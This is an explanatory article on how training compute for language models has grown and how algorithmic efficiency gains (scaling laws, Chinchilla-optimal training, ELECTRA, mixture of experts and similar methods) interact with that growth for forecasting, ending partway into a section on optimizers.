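# Compute growth and efficiency gains in language models, and how to forecast from them

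## What would it mean for efficiency to offset scaling?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They have improved since about 2018 because developers use far more computation for each new generation and because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. Whether the second trend "offsets" the first depends on what "offsets" means and on how fast efficiency is rising. Published estimates of that rate range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

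The two routes can be labelled "tick" and "tock", terms from Intel, which in 2007 began alternating two kinds of processor release. A tick moved a proven chip design onto a finer manufacturing process, and a tock put a new design on that process once it was proven. Intel gave up the alternation in 2016, as moving to finer processes got slower. In *The Evolving "Tick Tock" AI Theory*, the blogger alby13 (2025) applies the labels to language models and dates the idea to September 2024. There, the tick is a large, expensive model and the tock is a smaller, cheaper one that performs almost as well. Usage is not settled. In the "tick-tock-boom" cycle proposed by Müller (2025), the tick condenses a lab's largest model into an economical one, which is roughly alby13's tock. Wider definitions are more useful for forecasting. A tick is any increase in the computation that goes into a model, and a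 tock is any change that gets the same result with less computation.

In language models, ticks and tocks overlap instead of alternating as Intel's did. Google's T5, from 2019, used about ten times as much computation as RoBERTa, a text-understanding model that Facebook had released a few months earlier. In March 2020, *More Efficient NLP Model Pre-training with ELECTRA* (Clark and Luong, 2020) reported a model that matched RoBERTa with less than a quarter of the computation.

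### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. FLOP alone measures an amount of work.) Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and a simple rule gives a good approximation:

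training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, or C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to work out how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10²³. The rule ignores some smaller terms, such as the extra computation needed to relate tokens to each other across long passages. In "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, N is the number of parameters active for each token.

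Our World in Data describes scaling as an increase in model size, data and compute, which typically have to grow together. In the formula, any two of them determine the third, but compute can still grow while the model stays the same size. Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B both have 70 billion parameters, but Meta trained the first on about 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion. Training compute rose by a factor of 7.5, from about 8.4e23 to 6.3e24 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI uses this pair as its example of scaling compute without scaling the model.

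Training compute of 1e25 FLOP is a useful reference point. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it and Llama 3 70B just below it.

### Loss, and the three places where compute goes

Developers first spend compute on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The standard measure of how well it predicts is the loss. At each position in a text it has not seen, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A loss of 3 corresponds to about 20 tokens and a loss of 2 to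 about 7. Losses can be compared fairly only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

Loss falls with compute in a regular but stingy manner. A scaling law, meaning a formula fitted to many training runs, typically has the form

L = E + a × C^(−α)

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is not fully predictable, and a and α are constants from the fit. If α is 0.15, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the reducible part, and the next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what remains. This is why researchers talk about compute in multiples. An extra 1e24 FLOP is a large step for a model of GPT-3's size and hardly matters to one at 1e26.

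Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as fine-tuning it on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. Inference is running the finished model. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and a larger model takes more compute every time someone uses it. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, cost users $150 per million output tokens, against $10 for GPT-4o, according to alby13. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so inference overtakes training in total compute once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. For Llama 3 70B, that threshold is 45 trillion tokens, leaving post-training aside. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to train a smaller model for longer than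 would be best for training alone.

The three uses partly substitute for each other. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, though more compute in initial training still helps. Most of these newer improvements do not show up in loss. A model that reinforcement learning has made much better at mathematics may predict ordinary web text no better than before, so an efficiency estimate based on loss can differ from one based on test scores, and both can be correct.

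### Effective compute

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better algorithms, better data and better training techniques all as sources of efficiency, since each lets a model reach the same capabilities with less computation. To put such gains on the same scale as hardware, researchers convert them into compute. Choose a reference date and a result, for instance a certain loss or a certain score on a test. Find out how much compute the reference-date methods need for that result, and how much today's methods need. The ratio is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, and

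effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the reference date

A training run of 1e25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 3e25 FLOP. It should do about as well as a run of 3e25 FLOP with the reference year's methods. ELECTRA was a little over four times as efficient as RoBERTa.

Under this definition, the size of an efficiency gain depends on the result chosen to measure it. If researchers add a lot of program code to the training data, the gain will look large on a programming test and small on a history test. The gain also varies with the score chosen, unless the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every score. Sometimes the old method could not have reached the result with any amount of compute, so the ratio has no finite value. A claim that efficiency rises by some factor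 each year is therefore incomplete without the test and score used to measure it.

Physical compute and efficiency are separate factors in the formula, but gains in one may depend on the other. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founders, has argued that models must "first get larger before they can get smaller", because developers need large models to turn messy internet text into better training data for small ones. If Karpathy is right, some of the gain counted as efficiency would not exist without earlier spending on compute. A forecaster can't assume that one factor would continue unchanged if the other stopped growing.

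### Two meanings of "offset"

This example assumes round numbers, for illustration only. The compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 5 each year. Algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3 each year, about the rate that Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, gave for language models in the podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (AXRP, 2024). Hardware also improves, so a dollar buys 1.3 times as many FLOP each year. (*The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) mentions an earlier example of this tendency, a 38% fall that Google had reported in the cost of training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network.) The largest run in year 0 takes 1e25 FLOP and costs $50 million.

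| Year | Largest run, FLOP | Its effective compute | Its cost | FLOP to repeat the year-0 result | Cost of repeating it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1e25 | 1e25 | $50 million | 1e25 | $50 million |
| 1 | 5e25 | 1.5e26 | $190 million | 3.3e24 | $13 million |
| 2 | 2.5e26 | 2.3e27 | $740 million | 1.1e24 | $3.3 million |
| 3 | 1.3e27 | 3.4e28 | $2.8 billion | 3.7e23 | $0.8 million |

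Effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 each year. The compute needed for the old result falls to a third each year, and the cost of reaching it falls by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9.

The table shows both meanings of "offset". In the first, efficiency cancels the growth in compute that developers need. The two right-hand columns show that a developer who only wants to match the year-0 result needs less than a twenty-fifth of the compute after three years. In the second, efficiency multiplies what growing compute achieves, without saving anyone money. The largest run in year 3 uses 125 times as much physical compute as the largest run in year 0 and has about 3,400 times as much effective compute.

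An efficiency gain of 3 times a year can lead to either outcome, so measuring it more precisely will not tell us which one to expect. The outcome depends on how much capability developers want. If they were content for effective compute to grow 3 times a year, they could keep physical compute constant. If they want it to grow 15 times a year, they still need to increase physical compute fivefold each year. The multiplying sense can be calculated once the gain is known, but the cancelling sense is a claim about how companies and their customers behave, so it needs evidence about spending.

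A single model can be misleading evidence that efficiency gains are offsetting scaling. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI's compute per flagship model had gone down, mostly because of deadlines. Post-training takes a lot of experimentation, especially on larger and newer models, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors (Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding), so it put its effort into post-training a smaller model. OpenAI still had uses for more compute, and Epoch expected that GPT-6 would probably not repeat the drop.

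### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The efficiency column of any such calculation could also refer to either of two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain that applies to the largest training runs of the day. The worked example uses 3 for both, but the actual values may differ considerably from each other.

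The main reason is that followers have help that leaders lack. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to match an existing larger one. Epoch AI explains that a simple way to do this is to have the larger model write a high-quality dataset for the smaller one. This can make it much cheaper to match last year's best model. It helps much less when a developer is trying to surpass every available model, because there is no stronger model to imitate. Followers also know that the result is possible, and often which test they have to pass, so they can aim their data and training at it. Catch-up can therefore be fast while frontier progress is slow. The reverse could also happen if a new method helps only in very large runs. Leaders would then gain a lot, while a small developer trying to match an old result would gain almost nothing.

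Confusing the catch-up rate with the rate of frontier progress quickly leads to large forecasting errors. Suppose catch-up is 10-fold a year and frontier progress is 3-fold, with physical compute growing 5-fold a year as before. The effective compute of the largest runs then grows 15-fold a year. A forecaster who estimates the catch-up rate from falling costs and uses it in the same formula will get 50-fold, and after three years the forecast will be about 37 times too high.

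Neil Thompson of MIT has calculated what the two positions imply for competition, using annual growth rates close to those in the table: 2.8 times for algorithms, 1.4 for hardware and 3.6 for investment. At these rates, the leading developers' effective compute grows about 14 times a year. A developer limited to $1,000 a year gains only from algorithms and hardware, so its effective compute grows about 3.9 times a year. The ratio between them increases every year, but the gap in loss widens and then narrows, because under the scaling law each further multiplication of compute reduces the leaders' loss by less. If both start from the same point and α is 0.15, the gap is widest after about three and a half years. Thompson finds the same pattern after converting loss into benchmark performance. The calculation assumes that both developers gain the same 2.8 times a year from algorithms. If the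 small developer can also distill the leaders' models, the gap will start to close earlier, and if the best new methods work only at large scale, it will close later.

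## How fast has the compute behind language models grown?

The fivefold yearly growth in the example above is close to the real rate. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Earlier estimates for AI systems in general ranged from almost no growth to a factor of more than 11 a year. The supply of AI chips is now growing more slowly than fivefold a year, so training compute may not keep growing this fast.

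### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Four models that came out within 15 months show how steep the early steps were.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training data | Training compute, FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | about 1e21 |
| RoBERTa Large (Facebook) | July 2019 | 355 million | 160 GB of text, repeated to make about 2 trillion tokens | 4e21 to 8.5e21 |
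| T5 (Google) | October 2019 | 11 billion | 750 GB of web text, repeated to make about 1 trillion tokens | about 3e22 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | about 300 billion tokens | 3.1e23 |

Some of the compute figures are rough. OpenAI did not publish how long it trained GPT-2, so the figure here is derived from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which equates 1e27 FLOP with a million GPT-2 training runs. For RoBERTa, the 6ND rule gives about 4e21 FLOP, but Epoch AI lists 8.5e21. For T5, the compute is about 3ND rather than 6ND, because one half of the model reads the input, the other writes the output, and each token passes through only one of them.

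Each model added something besides size. With GPT-2, OpenAI showed that a model trained only to predict web text could do some translation, summarizing and question answering. Facebook's RoBERTa copied Google's BERT and was barely larger, but Facebook trained it for longer on ten times as much text. It got much better results, which showed that BERT's design could do much more with better training. Google's T5 treated every language task as text in and text out, and its developers used this common format to compare training methods. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters.

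### The 2020 scaling law

Four months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers had published a quantitative reason to build it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When only one factor held a model back, the loss followed a simple power law in that factor:

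L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for parameters

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for tokens of data

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for compute, divided optimally between the two

Here C is in petaflop/s-days (8.64e19 FLOP each). The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, using ten times as much compute lowers it by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. But the trend in compute held across eight orders of magnitude, which made it useful for planning. The shape of the network hardly mattered in comparison. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

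The data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, so it might seem better to spend extra compute on data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out this apparent contradiction with the paper's advice. A further formula in the paper resolves it. This one describes how loss falls during training, where S is the number of steps and each step adjusts the parameters once, after a batch of text:

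L = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Suppose a developer has trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for 10,000 steps and now has ten times as much compute. If the batch size stays fixed, compute is proportional to parameters times steps.

| Option | Size term | Steps term | Loss (terms rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2.28 | 0.31 | 2.58 |
| Same model, 10 times the steps | 2.28 | 0.05 | 2.33 |
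| 10 times the parameters, same steps | 1.91 | 0.31 | 2.21 |
| 5 times the parameters, twice the steps | 2.01 | 0.18 | 2.19 |

Longer training nearly eliminates the steps term, but that term was already small. Most of the loss is in the size term, which only a larger model reduces. In the full fit, which also lets the batch size vary, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27. Ten times as much compute should go into a model about 5 times as large, with only about twice as much data.

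The fit gives roughly 310 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens for GPT-3's compute budget. OpenAI chose a smaller model and more data than that, but other developers favored size more heavily. In October 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia released Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 8.6e23 FLOP, which by the 6ND rule implies about 270 billion tokens, fewer than GPT-3 had. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found instead that data should grow about as fast as model size.

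The 2020 formulas also set no minimum for the loss, although text is never fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues saw that their trends for data and compute would eventually contradict each other, and estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6e23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance at that point. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 24 times that much compute and was clearly better than the models before it, so scaling was still useful beyond that point, whether or not the original trends still held.

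### From a 3.4-month doubling to 5 times a year

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the training compute of 15 AI systems and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and argued that growth had stalled almost as soon as the 2018 paper came out. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as DeepMind's Go system AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017.

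Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, tried to reconcile the two results with a much larger dataset of 123 systems. Until about 2010, compute doubled every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. After that, as deep learning took off, it doubled about every 6 months. In late 2015, starting with the first AlphaGo, large companies began training models that used around 100 times as much compute as the rest. Compute for these giant models doubled about every 10 months. A line through a handful of systems can't separate the two groups, so growth looks very fast if the line runs from ordinary models in 2012 to giant ones in 2017, and seems to stop if the line starts with a giant model in 2017.

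This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a separate, slower trend among large models was thin. Sevilla and colleagues chose the group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. The group had only 16 models, and the interval for its doubling time ran from 8 to 17 months. The researchers themselves said that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

Later models provide a rough test of these trends. The table below extends each trend from GPT-3 in May 2020 to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. These are simple extrapolations, not the researchers' own forecasts.

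| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied largest run, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 systems, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 8e28 FLOP |
| The "stall", 2018 to 2020 | over 24 months | under 1.4 times | under 2e24 FLOP |
| Ordinary models, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 5e26 FLOP |
| Large models, 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times | 2e25 FLOP |

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5e26 FLOP, so the trend for ordinary models was almost exactly right. The trend for large models, which seems the natural choice for forecasting the largest run, was too low by a factor of more than 20. The close match is partly luck, because it depends on the two models at the ends, but the long trend with many data points was much more accurate than the short trends with few.

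Epoch AI found similar growth rates, of 4 to 5 times a year, for notable models in general, frontier models, the top language models and the top models within leading companies, and recommends that range as the baseline for forecasts. The growth comes from using more chips at once, training for longer and using better chips. Because chips also deliver more compute per dollar over time, training costs have grown more slowly than compute, at about 3.5 times a year.

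### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The trend describes the largest runs, which do not always produce the best models. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times as much compute as GPT-4. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a model falling below the earlier growth trend. Each previous GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and the publication Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP to continue that trend. OpenAI almost certainly used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, though neither figure is public.

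Deadlines and competition pushed OpenAI towards a smaller model, but the underlying cause was a change in what a given amount of compute could achieve. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute by a factor of about ten and get the same performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could match it by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

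A shortage of high-quality training problems, as well as of time, probably kept OpenAI from applying the same methods at GPT-4.5's scale.

This reduction in compute was also hard to repeat. Expanding post-training added little compute at first because it began at about 1% of the budget, but Epoch cites an estimate that it was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would match a fixed pretraining budget 100 times its initial size after eight months. From then on, each tripling of post-training compute would add at least as much as the whole original budget. This was Epoch's main reason for expecting GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

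These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research and development compute, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. So its total compute for research and development almost certainly rose, even though the compute used for the final training run fell. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute arguably counts toward the smaller model too.

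Little is public about the models that followed. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, is 1.5e26 FLOP, which it labels "speculative". A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, are the right size for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP. That would be no more than Grok 4. There is no comparable figure for the flagship models of 2026 to test the GPT-6 prediction against. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at 4 to 5 times a year would put the largest run at about 4e27 to 5e27 FLOP by December 2026.

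### Chip supply

Chip sales are easier to observe than training runs. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July.

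Quarterly sales can also jump. Google gets its TPU chips through the chip company Broadcom, whose shipments doubled in total computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips rose 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

Developers train on all the chips already installed, so total capacity matters more than one quarter's sales. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put the growth of that total at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. More recently, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found growth of 2.6 times over a single year. A slowdown like this is what one would expect after 2023, since the growth of a total gradually settles towards the growth of what is added to it. (Li's larger figure, 4.6 times, measures the capacity to run AI agents,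 which depends on more than raw operations per second.)

### Money, power and time

Money is the most obvious limit. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5 times a year, it will reach about $6 billion in mid-2027 and $75 billion in mid-2029. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the 2029 run alone would cost almost twice as much as a year of spending at that rate. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times, so they may be able to afford such runs. But the cloud companies that build most of the data centers are running out of cash to pay for them. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their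 operations in the third quarter. After that, they would need savings, loans or new investors to cover the difference.

Turning money into compute also takes time. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. The chips then need buildings and electricity. xAI got its first Colossus site running within months in 2024 by converting an existing factory, but a new site that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million US homes, generally takes more than a year to build and connect.

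Epoch AI puts the Anthropic and Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips. An H100 can do about 1e15 operations per second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the whole site would produce about 2.4e27 FLOP in 100 days. A training run on the trend line for December 2026 would occupy the whole site for about six months.

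Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, too slow to sustain growth of 5 times a year in training compute on its own. Developers have made up the difference partly by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely, and if duration stopped growing while hardware kept its pace, training compute would grow only about 3 times a year. Developers can also link several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

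The leading labs can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fivefold a year while the global total grew 2.6-fold, their share would nearly double every year, and they would be using all the world's AI compute within about two years. A lab could then speed up its largest run only by taking chips from its own experiments and paying customers.

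## How do researchers make training cheaper?

A developer that can't get more chips can still train a better model by using its chips more efficiently. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so reducing either number saves compute. Some methods teach the model more per token, so it needs fewer tokens. Others use fewer parameters on each token. Low-precision arithmetic makes each operation faster without changing the number of operations.

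### Learning from every token

Google's BERT, the 2018 model that RoBERTa copied, learns by filling in blanks. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage and hides most of them, and the model guesses the originals from the words on both sides. Only these guesses count towards the loss, so the network processes every token in a 512-token passage but learns directly from about 77.

Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, found a way to learn from all 512. They train two networks together. A small one, the generator, fills in the blanks as BERT does, and its guesses go into the text. "The chef cooked the meal" might become "the chef ate the meal". The main network, the discriminator, then judges for every token whether it is the original or a replacement. (If the generator happens to guess the right word, the word counts as original.) Training minimizes

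generator's loss on the hidden tokens + λ × discriminator's loss on all tokens

where λ sets the balance between the two. A generator a quarter to half the size of the discriminator worked best, perhaps because a stronger one makes the task too hard. After pretraining, the developers throw the generator away.

The table compares scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

| Model | Training compute, FLOP | GLUE score |
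| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT (OpenAI, 2018) | 4.0e19 | 78.8 |
| BERT-Small | 1.4e18 | 75.1 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 1.4e18 | 79.9 |
| ELECTRA-Small, half trained | 7.1e17 | 79.0 |
| RoBERTa | 3.2e21 | 88.9 |
| ELECTRA-Large, 400,000 steps | 7.1e20 | 89.0 |

GPT used about 29 times as much compute as ELECTRA-Small (Clark and Luong put it at over 30) and still scored lower. That ratio is only a rough measure of the saving, because a half-trained ELECTRA-Small also beat GPT, with a 56th of its compute. GPT also reads only from left to right, a handicap on tests like these, so some of the gain comes from reading in both directions. BERT-Small, a fairer comparison, scored 4.8 points lower than ELECTRA-Small with the same compute. The large ELECTRA's fourfold saving over RoBERTa also held against XLNet, another leading model of 2019. These large models were trained on similar but not identical data.

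Clark and colleagues also used a mid-sized model to test where the gain came from. BERT scored 82.2 and ELECTRA scored 85.0. When ELECTRA learned from only 15% of the tokens, it scored 82.4, while a BERT-like model that predicted every token scored 84.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning from every token.

The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), compared a wider range of objectives. Filling in blanks scored 83.0 on GLUE, continuing a passage from its first part scored 80.7, and putting shuffled words back in order scored 73.2. Variations on filling in blanks made little difference. Hiding 10%, 15% or 25% of the tokens gave nearly the same scores, and only 50% was clearly worse on some tests. Google's researchers concluded that developers should choose among these variants mainly by how much computation they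 require. They had T5 write out only the missing phrases instead of the whole passage, because shorter sequences train faster.

### Why generative models kept next-token prediction

These results are weak evidence for training GPT-style models to fill in blanks. Those models never had the problem that ELECTRA solved. As Clark and Luong noted, a left-to-right model already learns from every token, because it has to predict each one. ELECTRA's discriminator also can't write, since it only labels each token "original" or "replaced". T5 can write, but its tests measured performance after further training on each task. OpenAI wanted GPT-3 to handle new tasks from the prompt alone, which suits a left-to-right model because it continues text both in training and in use. ELECTRA's gain was real, but it did little for the generative models that now dominate, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply it into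 estimates of their progress.

Researchers have tried to make models learn more from each position in the text by training them to predict several upcoming tokens at once, a method called multi-token prediction. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, attached several output heads to a shared network, each predicting a different upcoming token. To keep the comparison fair, they removed layers from the shared network to make room for the extra heads. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a model of the same size that predicted only the next token.

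The method does not help in every case, and it made the smallest models worse at programming. At 7 billion parameters, predicting four tokens raised the score on the second test from 30.0% to 33.8% after training on 200 billion tokens. After 1 trillion tokens, the gain on that test was smaller, from 40.7% to 43.1%, and the gain on the first test had disappeared. On multiple-choice language tests, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four lowered scores slightly. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) argue in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* that predicting exact distant tokens is too hard to be useful for training. They instead trained models to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear, and got better overall results on nine language tests with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

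A more recent method, from *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026), starts by training the model on groups of tokens. It averages the internal representations of several neighboring tokens, and the model predicts which tokens are in the next group but not their order. With groups of 16, the model processes 16 times as much text for the same compute. The rest of training is ordinary next-token prediction. With this method, a model with 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, reached a slightly lower loss in 4,768 GPU-hours than ordinary training reached in 12,311.

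The saving from Peng and colleagues' method depends on having extra text. The faster run used about 2 trillion tokens, while the ordinary one used 1.05 trillion. In a smaller experiment where both methods used 105 billion tokens, ordinary training took 2.5 times as long but reached a lower loss (2.640, compared with 2.676). The method therefore suits developers who are shorter of chips than of data, but not those who are running out of good text.

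### Smaller models, more tokens

For the 2022 Chinchilla study, which overturned Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favor size, DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the effects of size and data together. Epoch AI later corrected an error in the published fit. The corrected version is

L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

Under this formula, GPT-3's budget of 3.15e23 FLOP could have gone into any of these models:

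| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss (terms rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 310 billion (the 2020 advice) | 170 billion | 0.05 | 0.16 | 2.03 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 |
| 50 billion | 1.05 trillion | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.99 |
| 10 billion | 5.25 trillion | 0.16 | 0.05 | 2.02 |

GPT-3 had too many parameters for the amount of data it was trained on. The best split of its training compute is close to 50 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. This split would improve loss by only 0.02, but loss falls so slowly with compute that getting the same improvement by scaling up would take a fair amount more compute. With the best split, OpenAI could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 1.9e23 FLOP, reducing compute by a factor of 1.6. For Megatron-Turing NLG, which had even more parameters relative to its data,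 the reduction would have been a factor of about 3.

DeepMind tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

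Correcting the ratio of training tokens to parameters was a one-time gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, suggests that the mistake went uncorrected for two years because it cost little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs. Many developers now go well past 20 tokens per parameter to get a model that is cheaper to run. The ratio for Llama 3 70B was over 200.

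### Mixture of experts

An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process each token, so the computation per token grows with the model's size. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can be made larger without a proportional increase in computation. Most of a language model's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces each of these layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router. The router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs.

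*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives about 9.7e24 FLOP. A dense model of the same total size would have needed 33 times as much compute.

The efficiency gain should be measured against a dense model that performs equally well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, puts that gain at a factor of about 2, or perhaps 3 with DeepSeek's refinements. It is smaller than 33 because a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would be more capable than V4-Pro.

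The method has drawbacks that don't show up in a FLOP count. All 1.6 trillion parameters have to sit in memory, spread over many chips, and the chips must pass tokens to each other. The router can also keep choosing the same few experts, which leaves the others idle and poorly trained. Older designs added a penalty for imbalance to the loss, which interfered with learning to predict text. Since V3, DeepSeek has mostly balanced the experts by lowering the routing scores of overused ones and raising those of underused ones, with only a small penalty in the loss.

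### Better optimizers

After each batch of text, the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. Adam, the usual choice for most of the past decade, sets the size of each parameter's update separately, based on its recent gradients.

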